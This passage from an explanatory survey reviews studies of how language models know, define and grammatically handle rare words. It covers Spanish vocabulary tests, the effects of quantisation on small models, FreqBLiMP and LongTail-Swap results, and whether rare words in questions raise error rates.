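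A larger comparison by many of the same researchers did include invented words. Martínez, Conde and colleagues tested seven models in October 2023 and published the final version in December 2024. They used three multiple-choice tests (the 80 TOEFL questions, 150 English questions written for university students, and 80 of those questions translated into Spanish) and a yes/no test in each language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with real and invented words scored separately.

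| Model | TOEFL | English meanings | Spanish meanings | English: real | English: invented | Spanish: real | Spanish: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.3 | 91.3 | 73.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 96.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 93.9 | 96.0 | 76.4 | 87.5 | 95 | 96.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.8 | 99.3 | 68.8 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
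| GPT-3.5 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 100 | 95 | 96.7 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 46.4 |

GPT-4 made one mistake on all the English tests combined, choosing "rage" instead of "manner" for the common word *fashion*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 made the same mistake. *Fashion* can mean something close to "rage", as in "all the rage", so the models may have known the word but chosen the wrong sense.

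The models had the most trouble with the invented Spanish words. Mistral 7B recognised every real word but also accepted every invented one, so the usual formula would give it a score of zero on that test. When the researchers asked what the invented words meant, the models readily supplied definitions and translations. The researchers removed two of the strings, *vegada* and *capillo*, from the test because they turned out to be in some Spanish dictionaries.

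### Which Spanish words could open models define?

In *Open Source Conversational LLMs do not know most Spanish words*, Conde, González and colleagues (2024) took 100 random words from a dictionary of contemporary Spanish. They asked 12 open models to define each word and write two sentences, one containing the word and a related one that complemented its meaning without using it. An experienced teacher of Spanish compared the answers with the dictionary.

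The models correctly defined between 19 and 66 of the words and used between 0 and 25 correctly. Mixtral 8x7B had the best definitions but used only 17 words correctly. Using a word was harder partly because a model also had to write a suitable second sentence, so it could fail even if it knew the word.

Many of the mistakes involved English. Some models answered partly in English or invented hybrids such as *meana* for "mean". Yi-6B translated *ardilla* (squirrel) into English as "rabbit". Other models gave false etymologies, or definitions that conflicted with how they used the word in a sentence. Bloomz, for instance, defined *tundidor* as a shy person but used it as the name of a machine.

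Models tended to fail more often on rarer words. The rank correlation between a word's frequency and the number of models that failed to define it was −0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. But frequency left much unexplained. Eight of the 12 models failed to define *minuto* (minute), the most common word in the sample.

The shortage of Spanish training text probably explains much of this. Conde and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text contained about 181 billion words of English and 1.5 billion of Spanish. An English word that occurs once per ten million words would have appeared about 18,000 times, and an equally rare Spanish word about 150 times. However, three models designed for several languages or adapted to Spanish did no better than the others.

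Conde and colleagues also tried yes/no questions and found them unreliable. The Gemma model answered no for all 100 words. Its answers matched the teacher's verdict 80% of the time because it could define only 20 of the words, but they did not distinguish those 20 from the rest.

### How well do recent small models define rare English words?

Singh and colleagues tested 27 open models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They mainly studied quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits. To measure its effect, they first checked how many rare words each model knew before heavy compression. Those baseline scores are the most direct evidence on whether recent models know what rare words mean.

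A Google model had proposed the 429 words, and the researchers used word frequencies and dictionaries to check that they were rare and real. They gave each model two tasks:

- **Define the word** in one concise sentence. A program marked the definition correct if it contained one of about seven accepted synonyms or phrases, allowing for different endings.
- **Use the word** in three sentences about a given topic, without defining it. The models did this three times per word. A program checked only whether the word appeared, and nobody marked whether the model had used it in the right sense.

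Before heavy compression, the models defined this many of the words:

| Model size | Number of models | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 8 | 62% to 87% | 75% |
| 2.6 to 4 billion | 10 | 89% to 94% | 91% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 9 | 82% to 96% | 89% |

Three of the largest models were already lightly compressed, because the uncompressed versions didn't fit on the researchers' hardware.

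These scores are too low, because the program rejected many correct definitions that used unexpected wording. To measure the error, Singh and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, mark all 98,409 definitions in the study. Its marks were about 10 points higher on average. They were also reliable. A person who had consulted three dictionaries gave the same mark on 62 of 65 definitions. By the model's marks, models under 2 billion parameters would average about 87% instead of 75%. The program's strict marking may also explain why the largest models scored no higher than those with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

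The results are much better than BERT's on rare words, although the two tests are too different to compare scores directly. There is also little evidence here that a model needs a large token vocabulary to know rare words. Phi-3, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, defined 92% of the words, while Gemma 3n, a model of about the same size with a vocabulary of 262,000, defined 91%.

### What happens when a model is compressed?

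Singh and colleagues then repeated the tests on versions of each model with progressively fewer bits per parameter, down to about 2.6 where available. Storage at about 2.6 bits is usually called 2-bit because most of the parameters get two bits. The table shows the results for 11 of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Words defined | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 68% → 54% | 60% → 71% |
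| LFM2-700M | 0.7 billion | 69% → 40% | 93% → 85% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 billion | 84% → 48% | 91% → 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 82% → 32% | 89% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 87% → 29% | 78% → 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 89% → 77% | 96% → 92% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 billion | 94% → 2% | 97% → 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 91% → 52% | 94% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 90% → 87% | 95% → 91% |
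| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 billion | 89% → 87% | 99% → 98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 96% → 94% | 98% → 98% |

When stored at 2 bits, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had previously got right. The smallest had no 2-bit version, so its result is for 3-bit storage. Of the 19 larger models, 15 lost 14% or less. Three of the other four, including Phi-3.5, stopped producing usable text, and Phi-4-mini lost 43% of its definitions.

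The small models usually kept using words they could no longer define. Granite-4.0-H-1B, which no longer recognised *dirge* after compression, still included the word in every sentence when asked. In one, a doctor prescribed a dirge for a patient's health problems. A user who saw only such sentences might not realise the model had lost the meaning. The table's one apparent improvement, Qwen2.5-0.5B's higher score for using words, came from the model mechanically repeating the word it was given.

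Singh and colleagues suggest that the compression method explains the difference. It stores the embeddings and output vectors more precisely than the layers between them. Copying a word from the prompt relies mostly on the embeddings and output vectors, while composing a definition relies on the less precise layers. The researchers didn't examine the models' parameters, so this explanation is untested.

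Milder compression did much less harm. With the usual form of 4-bit storage, the default download for many of these models, those with at least a billion parameters kept nearly all of their definitions. The result can also depend on who compressed the model. Two 2-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers lost 61% and 44% of their definitions.

### Did the models lose rare words because they were rare?

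Writing a definition is harder than copying a word into a sentence, so compression might damage definitions of common words as well as rare ones. To check, Singh and colleagues also had 11 of the models define 100 common words. Their median Zipf value was 4.97, which is about one occurrence per 11,000 words. The table shows the share of correct definitions that five of the small models lost with 2-bit storage.

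| Model | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 4% gain | 42% loss |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 12% loss | 44% loss |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 8% loss | 49% loss |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30% loss | 61% loss |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37% loss | 67% loss |

Performance suffered more on rare words in all eight models under 2 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The task was the same for both groups of words, so its difficulty can't explain the gap.

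The researchers also compared rare words with even rarer ones. They took the words that each model had defined correctly before compression and divided them into thirds by frequency. LFM2-1.2B lost 51% of the rarest third and 21% of the least rare. The same pattern was significant in six of the seven small models with a 2-bit version. It was significant in only two when the researchers included words that a model had failed to define before compression, but the model had no correct definitions of those words to lose.

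A small model therefore seems to store the meanings of rare words less firmly, even when the uncompressed model can define them. This fits the view that a model learns rare words less well because it has fewer examples of them.

Among the 23 models that still worked with 2-bit storage, those with more parameters lost fewer definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation for vocabulary size was only 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. However, vocabulary size is only an indirect measure of how much words are split up, and Singh and colleagues didn't report how many tokens each word took.

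Model families differ in more than size, but the pattern also appeared within families that used a single tokeniser. In five of six families, the largest model lost fewer definitions than the smallest, and in the sixth the difference was less than half a percentage point. Losses may depend on how much a model can store rather than how much of it runs at once. LFM2-8B-A1B has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only about 1.5 billion for each token, and it lost 9% of its definitions, far less than most models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in total.

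A model's loss on ordinary text was a poor guide to how many definitions it kept. With 2-bit storage, loss on a sample of Wikipedia rose by similar amounts for Qwen2.5-7B (0.37 nats) and Granite-4.0-H-1B (0.39 nats), but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%.

### Can compression do more harm to popular facts?

Singh and colleagues cite a study of factual knowledge that points the other way. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They asked the models questions about popular and obscure subjects and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. The models tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy on popular subjects, though mild compression affected both about equally.

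The models still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately, except when compression had ruined the models altogether. Before compression, their accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on popular subjects. For example, if accuracy fell from 50% to 40% on popular subjects and from 20% to 18% on obscure ones, it would have dropped by a fifth on the popular subjects and a tenth on the obscure ones, but it would still be 22 points higher on the popular subjects.

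The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how popular their subjects were, not by how frequent their words were. They also tested models of a size at which Singh and colleagues found little loss of definitions. The results do mean that the pattern for rare words in small models may not hold for all rare knowledge.

### What about the strongest models of 2026?

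A brief search of research papers found no test of how well the strongest models of 2026 define words of different frequencies, or archaic or dialect words. Such a test may exist elsewhere. *LongTail-Swap* sorts words by frequency, but its published scores are for small models trained on at most 100 million words. The failures of heavily compressed models with a billion parameters are not evidence that much larger models fail too.

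While preparing their study, Singh and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model of 2026, to expand the list of accepted synonyms for their 429 rare words. A person checked the entries for 20 randomly chosen words and found them all acceptable. This indirectly suggests that the model knew most of the words, but the sample was small. Even if the model had got one word in ten wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no mistakes about 12% of the time. The task was also easier than writing a definition from scratch, because each word already had one synonym. Nearly all the words were in WordNet, so the check provides no evidence about dialect words that general dictionaries leave out.

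## Do models keep their grammar when the words are rare?

Models mostly keep their grammar when the words are rare. When White and Arase filled 67 types of sentence with rare words instead of common ones, seven open models became only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points worse at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Accuracy fell more where the grammar depends on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. People also had trouble with many of those sentences.

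### Why compare two sentences?

A model may give a sentence a low probability because it breaks a rule of grammar, or because it says something that people seldom say. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out why a minimal pair can separate the two. They suppose that a writer has a message *m* to express and words it correctly except for a small probability ε of a grammatical error. If there are *K* equally likely errors, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of one particular faulty version are roughly

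*P*(correct) ≈ *P*(*m*) × (1 − ε)

*P*(faulty) ≈ *P*(*m*) × ε/*K*

Both lines include the probability of the message, so it cancels when we compare them. The log-probabilities differ by about ln(*K*/ε), however unusual the message is. If ε is 0.01 and *K* is 10, the difference is about 6.9 nats for a sentence about a dog or a bhikkhuni.

Comparing the probabilities of sentences with different meanings can give the wrong answer about which is grammatical. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about more than one moon. The effect of meaning on probability mostly cancels out when a test compares *this book* with *these book*, but less so when it replaces one verb with another, which changes the meaning.

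The standard set of minimal pairs is *BLiMP*, which covers 67 types of sentence. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the pairs from templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of about 3,000 words. When 20 people judged a sample, the majority judgment matched the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. Most of the words are common, so a high score on *BLiMP* doesn't show that a model can apply the same grammar to rare ones.

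### FreqBLiMP

White and Arase kept BLiMP's 67 sentence types and generated 1,000 new pairs of each type in three frequency bands. The common band covers Zipf values of 3.5 to 5.5, and the two rare bands cover 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2. They varied the nouns, verbs and adjectives but left names and words such as *the* and *by* alone. BLiMP's vocabulary had too few rare words, so they added thousands from dictionaries and databases, along with the grammatical information the templates need.

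As expected, rare words made sentences much less probable. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 nats, which makes each word about 13 times less probable on average. Word frequency alone would account for about 2.1 nats of this drop, because three or four of the eight words in a typical sentence vary between bands, and the median varied word is about 160 times rarer in the rarest band than in the common one.

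Accuracy hardly changed. The table shows how often each model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. These are base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots.

| Model | Common | Rare | Rarest | Change, common to rarest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
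| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

The strength of the preference barely changed either. On average, models favored the acceptable sentence by 2.70 nats in the common band and 2.62 in the rarest. Larger models weren't consistently less affected by rare words than smaller ones.

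White and Arase also asked the models in a prompt whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the acceptable sentence than for the unacceptable one. Hu and colleagues point out that such questions can underestimate a model's grammar, because a correct answer also depends on how well the model handles the word "grammatical". Gemma-4-E4B scored close to chance, so White and Arase left it out of their analysis of this method. The other six base models scored 1.6 to 4.5 points lower on the rarest band than on the common band.

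Chatbots did better when asked directly than when judged by sentence probabilities. The version of Gemma-4-31B trained to follow instructions scored 88.3% when asked but only 58.9% by probabilities. That training had apparently made the probability of a bare sentence a poor measure of the model's grammatical ability. With the rarest words, its accuracy when asked fell by 1.4 points, while the corresponding versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.2 and 4.5 points.

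### Where do the losses gather?

The average decline is small, but some sentence types changed a lot, in both directions. The table shows some of the largest changes, averaged over six base models. The examples come from different frequency bands, and a slash separates the acceptable wording from the unacceptable one.

| What the pair tests | Example | Accuracy when asked, common words | Change when asked (points) | Change by sentence probability (points) |
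|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun *herself* refers to | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself / the same with the two nouns exchanged | 90.5% | −17.9 | −9.9 |
| Passive with *by* | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman | 91.4% | −15.1 | −14.1 |
| Leaving out the object | Shysters thieve / chasten | 87.0% | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| Passive without *by* | Splicers weren't readjusted / flounced | 93.5% | −13.5 | −9.6 |
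| Causing an event | Paula closed / emerged some box | 93.1% | −9.2 | −0.1 |
| Gender of a pronoun | Every opa isn't slicing himself / itself | 97.9% | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| Agreement despite a noun in between | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes / chafe | 82.3% | +5.0 | +9.1 |

The two methods give different results on whether a verb can leave out its object and whether it can describe causing an event. When scored by sentence probability, the models were right on only 67% and 73% of these pairs even with common words, about 20 points lower than when the models were asked. This left less room for accuracy to fall with rare words, so the nearly flat scores don't show that rare words did no harm.

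Accuracy when asked fell from 87.3% to 77.3% across all tests of which verbs can appear in which constructions, but rose from 92.0% to 94.4% on subject-verb agreement.

### "Readjusted" and "flounced"

Whether a passive sentence is acceptable can depend on its verb. English forms a passive by making the object of a verb its subject. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable because someone can readjust a thing. "Splicers weren't flounced" is unacceptable because "flounce", which means to move in a showy, angry way, doesn't take an object.

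The form of the two sentences doesn't show which one is grammatical, since both verbs end in *-ed* and follow *weren't*, and the rest of the wording is identical. A model can know exactly how the English passive works and still fail, because it also has to know that *flounce* takes no object in this sense. It could perhaps infer from the common word *adjust* that *readjust* takes an object, but *flounce* isn't built from a common word that would help. Agreement, by contrast, is visible in the word endings. In "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", even a reader who knows neither *yokel* nor *chafes* can tell that they match, because *yokel* has no *-s* and *chafes* has one.

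A rare verb's behavior is hard to learn from examples. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) contrasts *defenestrate* (to throw out of a window) with *last*. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although they have probably never heard either verb in the passive. Somehow they distinguish forms they haven't heard by chance from forms they haven't heard because they are ungrammatical. Linguists call this puzzle Baker's paradox.

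Leong and Linzen tested what evidence a model uses by changing its 100-million-word training text. In one experiment, they cut passive sentences with *drop* from 1,146 to 18 but kept nearly all the active ones. Passives of *drop* then became less acceptable to the models, though still usually more acceptable than passives of *last*. Changing the kinds of subjects and objects that a verb appeared with also had an effect. The models therefore used evidence from both a verb's constructions and its meaning, and a rare verb provides little of either kind.

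They also added an invented verb, always in the active voice, to between 0 and 2,000 sentences. The models gave test sentences with this verb lower probabilities than the same sentences with a real verb until the invented verb had appeared about 1,000 times. The models' preference for active over passive sentences grew with the number of active examples.

A word at the median of FreqBLiMP's rarest band would occur about 700,000 times in ten trillion words. If about 1,000 examples were enough for large models too, they should have little trouble with FreqBLiMP. Either a word's low share of the training text matters even when examples are plentiful, or something other than a lack of examples contributes to the decline.

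### Why can rare words make agreement easier?

Common words can make subject-verb agreement harder for models. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb must agree with *lieutenant*, but it comes just after *sergeants*, and "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. White and Arase's version with rare words is "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals". The structure is the same, but "zombis have" is a rare sequence. When accuracy was judged by sentence probability, an intervening noun of this kind lowered it by a median of 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 points with the rarest.

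Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* that the frequency of the competing form also matters for BERT. Two forms of a verb can differ greatly in frequency. In their training text, *combat* appeared 102 times as often as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. This may give FreqBLiMP's rarest band an advantage, because two forms in that band can differ in frequency by at most a factor of ten, compared with a hundred in the common band.

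A model still needs some examples of a verb to make it agree with its subject. Wei and colleagues removed 60 verbs from the training text, put them back in controlled numbers and retrained BERT each time. BERT usually needed between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. Most errors on rare forms occurred because BERT had not learned this, rather than because it failed to apply the agreement rule. Its error rate on the meaningless sentences was only slightly higher when it had never seen the subject and verb together (17.6%) than when it had (15.6%).

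Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, found no effect of frequency for nouns. They tested models on hundreds of nouns for people and animals, using ten kinds of sentence designed to test agreement and reflexive pronouns. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores, and models did no worse on nouns that occurred about 100 times than on nouns that occurred a million times. Some nouns were consistently harder than others, but not because they were rarer.

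### Are the rare sentences themselves doubtful?

A program generated the sentences in FreqBLiMP, and some are strange. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) had already criticised the original BLiMP for implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues answered that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a model's preference between them still reflects the grammar. This argument is convincing for agreement, but less so for pairs in which the two sentences use different verbs.

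Rare words also make it harder to be sure which sentence is wrong. A songster can be a woman, so "A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself" isn't clearly unacceptable. A dressmaker can flounce a skirt, meaning trim it with a ruffle, but can't flounce a splicer.

White and Arase had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 sentence types, including eight on which the models' performance had declined and three on which it had been stable. The judges could answer that they couldn't decide. The first two columns of figures are for the judges. The last two give the average accuracy of nine models when asked directly, first on all the pairs and then on those where at least two of the three judges chose the intended sentence.

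| Sentences | People correct when they decided | People undecided | Models, all pairs | Models, supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining types, common words | 97.7% | 15.6% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Declining types, rare words | 91.5% | 21.4% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Declining types, rarest words | 87.7% | 32.5% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Stable types, common words | 98.4% | 7.4% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Stable types, rarest words | 98.4% | 5.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

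On the declining types, people became less accurate and less willing to choose. With the rarest words, 53.8% of their "can't decide" answers cited unknown words, up from 1.8% with common ones. About 59% of their responses were both decided and correct. If they had guessed whenever they couldn't decide, and half of those guesses had been right, they would have scored about 75%, well below the models' 83.3%. The same calculation for common words gives about 90%, level with the models. Rare words therefore seem to have hurt people's performance at least as much as the models'.

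Keeping only the pairs that people supported reduced the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2, so doubtful sentences explain part of the decline but probably not all of it. The 4.2 figure could be too low, because discarding pairs whose words people didn't know may also have removed the words the models handled worst.

The strangeness of the sentences alone doesn't explain the decline. Judges rated the naturalness of acceptable sentences with the rarest words on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 2.27 for the declining types and 2.00 for the stable ones. People and models did well on the stable types even though those sentences were rated slightly less natural.

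This check was small and used different sentences in each band, and it leaves the results for some types uncertain. For example, the models' accuracy fell by 12.4 points on one construction with *there*. White and Arase treat that result with caution because so few rare verbs fit the construction that they had to use more common ones.

### Token length and familiar word pairs

Sentences in both bands averaged about eight words, but tokenisers split rare words into more pieces, so the average sentence had 9.7 tokens in the common band and 14.0 in the rarest. To check whether this caused the decline, White and Arase matched pairs from the two bands so that their average lengths differed by at most one token. Among the matched pairs, accuracy was 2.4 points lower in the rarest band, compared with 1.5 for all pairs, so longer token sequences can't explain the decline. The matching kept only a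 third of the pairs, which may be why the size of the decline changed.

Unfamiliar combinations of words could also explain the errors. White and Arase looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the combinations in the original BLiMP, 17.7% of those in FreqBLiMP's common band and 86.3% of those in its rarest band. Yet average accuracy fell by only 3.7 points from the original BLiMP to the rarest band. Among sentence pairs of the same type and frequency band, models scored 78.0% on the quarter with the most familiar combinations and 75.8% on the quarter with the least familiar. Familiar combinations help, but the effect is far smaller than the losses on passives.

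### The earlier version of the study

Six months earlier, White and Arase published a conference paper on the same project with a more reassuring title, *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only sentence probabilities. They replaced words in BLiMP's existing sentence pairs rather than generating new pairs.

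Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 2.2 points from common words to the rarest. But replacing the original words with common ones lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so the replacement itself lowered accuracy more than rarity did. In the later study, models scored a median of only 1.6 points lower on newly generated sentences with common words than on the original BLiMP.

The two versions give different results for some kinds of grammar. Agreement between words such as *this* and the following noun had the largest decline in the earlier version, at 3.6 points, but improved by 0.7 points in the later one. Results for verbs and their objects were more consistent, with declines of 3.5 and 4.1 points when measured by sentence probability. The evidence is therefore stronger for the small overall effect and the difficulty with particular verbs than for the exact ranking of sentence types.

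### What can a model learn from a few examples?

FreqBLiMP's word frequencies come from general text, not from the text its models were trained on. *LongTail-Swap*, by Robin Algayres and colleagues, avoids this problem by testing small models whose entire training text is public. The models came from BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The paper tested eight designs, each trained on a corpus of 10 million words and on one of 100 million.

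The researchers built the test from each corpus as follows:

1. They counted the nouns and verbs and grouped them by number of occurrences: once, two or three times, four to seven, and so on up to at least 512. They left out a rare form if other forms of the word were much more common.
2. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote sentences that used the words correctly.
3. They paired the sentences and exchanged the target words. "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" became sentences about a sleeping boat and a sailing cat.
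4. For tests of meaning, they checked that the corpus contained enough information. They gave the large model a corpus sentence with the target word replaced by *blick*, and asked which of two new sentences used *blick* correctly. They discarded pairs that it couldn't solve this way.

The test covers meaning, choosing the right form of a word (*sleep* or *sleeping*), and agreement (*the strategist analyzes* or *the strategists analyze*). For form and agreement, some of the tested forms never occurred in the corpus, although a related form did. The table shows how much lower average accuracy was for the rarest group of words than for the most common, and how the gap between the best and worst models changed. A ratio of 2 means the gap was twice as large for the rarest words as for the most common.

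| Test | Fall in accuracy, 10 million words | Fall in accuracy, 100 million words | Gap ratio, 10 million words | Gap ratio, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points | 1.44 | 3.80 |
| Form | 19.9 points | 17.5 points | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points | 0.90 | 1.26 |

Rare words reduced accuracy most on meaning and least on agreement, which fits the pattern in FreqBLiMP. Accuracy on meaning fell steadily as the models saw fewer examples of a word, though they still did better than chance on words they had seen only once. In models trained on 100 million words, accuracy on agreement had no reliable relationship with word frequency.

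Model design mattered more for rare words than for common ones. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, did best overall. It averaged 88% and 89% on the two versions of the test, while the weakest models averaged about 70%. In a separate experiment that compared tokenisers on one model design, splitting text into single characters gave the best results on form and agreement, probably because it exposes endings such as *-s* and *-ed*. Longer tokens were generally better for meaning.

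Models trained on the larger corpus also did better on rare words when the number of occurrences was the same. The extra text presumably taught them more about the words around the rare one, so they could learn more from each example. Showing a model one corpus sentence with the tested word in it, just before the test, raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points for words seen fewer than eight times, but made results worse for more common words.

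These falls are much larger than those in FreqBLiMP, but the two tests measure different things. *LongTail-Swap* measures how much a small model learns from a handful of examples, which matters for comparing models with children. FreqBLiMP tests much larger models on words that are rare in the language but may have appeared hundreds of thousands of times in their training text. A word that appears once in 100 million words may well be in a dictionary, but most strings that appear only once in ten trillion words are probably typing errors, names or one-off inventions.

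## Do rare words in a question lead to wrong answers?

Rare words probably make wrong answers a little more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a study of about 370,000 questions put to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rare words raised the share of unreliable answers by about one percentage point. In an experiment that reworded school maths problems, models scored about eight points lower when the wording was less common. The experiment suits the question better, but its rewording may have changed more than word frequency.

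### A survey of 370,000 questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a question that make a model more likely to hallucinate, meaning to give a plausible but false answer. They included rare words to see whether newer models still handled them badly, as Schick and Schütze (2019) had found BERT did.

The questions came from 13 public datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and other subjects. Some came with a passage that contained the answer, some were multiple choice, and the rest required the model to answer from memory. The study had four steps:

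1. GPT-4o checked each question for 17 features. It looked for niche jargon or uncommon words, especially words with much more frequent synonyms. The examples in its instructions included *syzygy* and *heteroscedasticity*. It found rare words in 39,242 questions, or about 11%.
2. GPT-4o rephrased each question, and the researchers kept six versions that were close to the original in meaning.
3. GPT-4o answered all six versions. A program scored the answers, relying mostly on a language model's verdict and partly on how closely the wording matched the expected answer.
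4. The researchers called a question safe if all six answers passed, risky if at least four failed, and borderline otherwise.

Overall, 31% of the questions were risky. The share was 8% when the model had a passage to consult and 45% when it had to answer from memory.

The table compares rare words with some of the other features. An odds ratio above 1 means that questions with the feature tended to have worse results. For a question with a 31% chance of being risky, a ratio of 1.10 raises the chance to about 33%, and 2.38 raises it to 52%. The last column shows how much the share of risky questions changed with the feature when the researchers compared questions that were similar in their other features, dataset and format. Each entry is a range because they used two methods.

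| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | Change in risky share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity ("Tell me about Tesla") | 2.38 | +19.9 to +21.2 |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8.3 to +10.3 |
| Negation | 1.36 | no estimate |
| Unclear references such as "it" or "that paper" | 1.24 | +5.9 to +7.1 |
| Words with several possible meanings | 1.10 | +1.4 to +1.6 |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
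| Names of people, places or organisations | 1.01 | −0.1 to 0 |
| A clear, verifiable answer | 0.33 | no estimate |

Rare words mattered far less than vagueness or complicated sentences. Before the adjustment, the median predicted risk was 9 points higher for questions with rare words than for those without, but most of that gap seems to have come from other differences between the two groups of questions.

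The study may understate the effect, because GPT-4o answered the rephrased questions and not the originals. The researchers had asked for versions with different words, so a question about a pusillanimous general could have become one about a cowardly general. A term like *heteroscedasticity* has no common synonym and would usually have stayed in the question. GPT-4o also labeled which words were rare, and its labels weren't checked against word frequency counts. Any mistakes would make the two groups of questions look more alike than they were.

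### Rare words or hard questions?

Even with a perfect measure of rarity, it's hard to tell whether a mistake came from the rare word or from some other difficulty in the question. "What causes rhabdomyolysis?" contains a rare word for the breakdown of muscle tissue, but it is also a medical question, and a model could define the word correctly and still get the causes wrong. The answer may also depend on a rare fact, which is a separate source of errors. Rare words are also usually split into more tokens, which could contribute to mistakes too.

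A fair test would change the word and leave everything else alone. For example:

- The repair took four weeks and two days. How many days did it take?
- The repair took four sennights and two days. How many days did it take?

*Sennight* is an old word for a week, so the answer to both questions is 30. The subject and the arithmetic are the same, and neither question requires any obscure fact. If a model could answer only the first, the cause would have to be the word itself or the extra tokens needed to represent it. Two more versions would help to tell these apart:

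| Wording | What a failure on this version, but not on the first, would suggest |
|---|---|
| "four weeks and two days" | (the version for comparison) |
| "four whole long weeks and two days" | Extra tokens disrupt the model even when the words are common |
| "four sennights and two days" | The model doesn't know the word, or the word disrupts its reasoning |
| "A sennight is a week", followed by the same question | The word disrupts the model's reasoning even when it has the meaning |

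One set of questions would prove little, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. The test would need hundreds of rare words, each with a common, exact synonym. Many rare words have no such synonym, which is often why people use them.

Other researchers have compared models' performance with their training text more broadly. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) use the popularity of words to study the influence of pre-training, the main stage of a model's training. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that simple statistics on the overlap between a benchmark's words and the training text predict how well models score on it. This correlation doesn't prove that the words themselves matter, because a benchmark whose words are common in the training text probably also covers familiar subjects.

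### What happens when only the wording changes?

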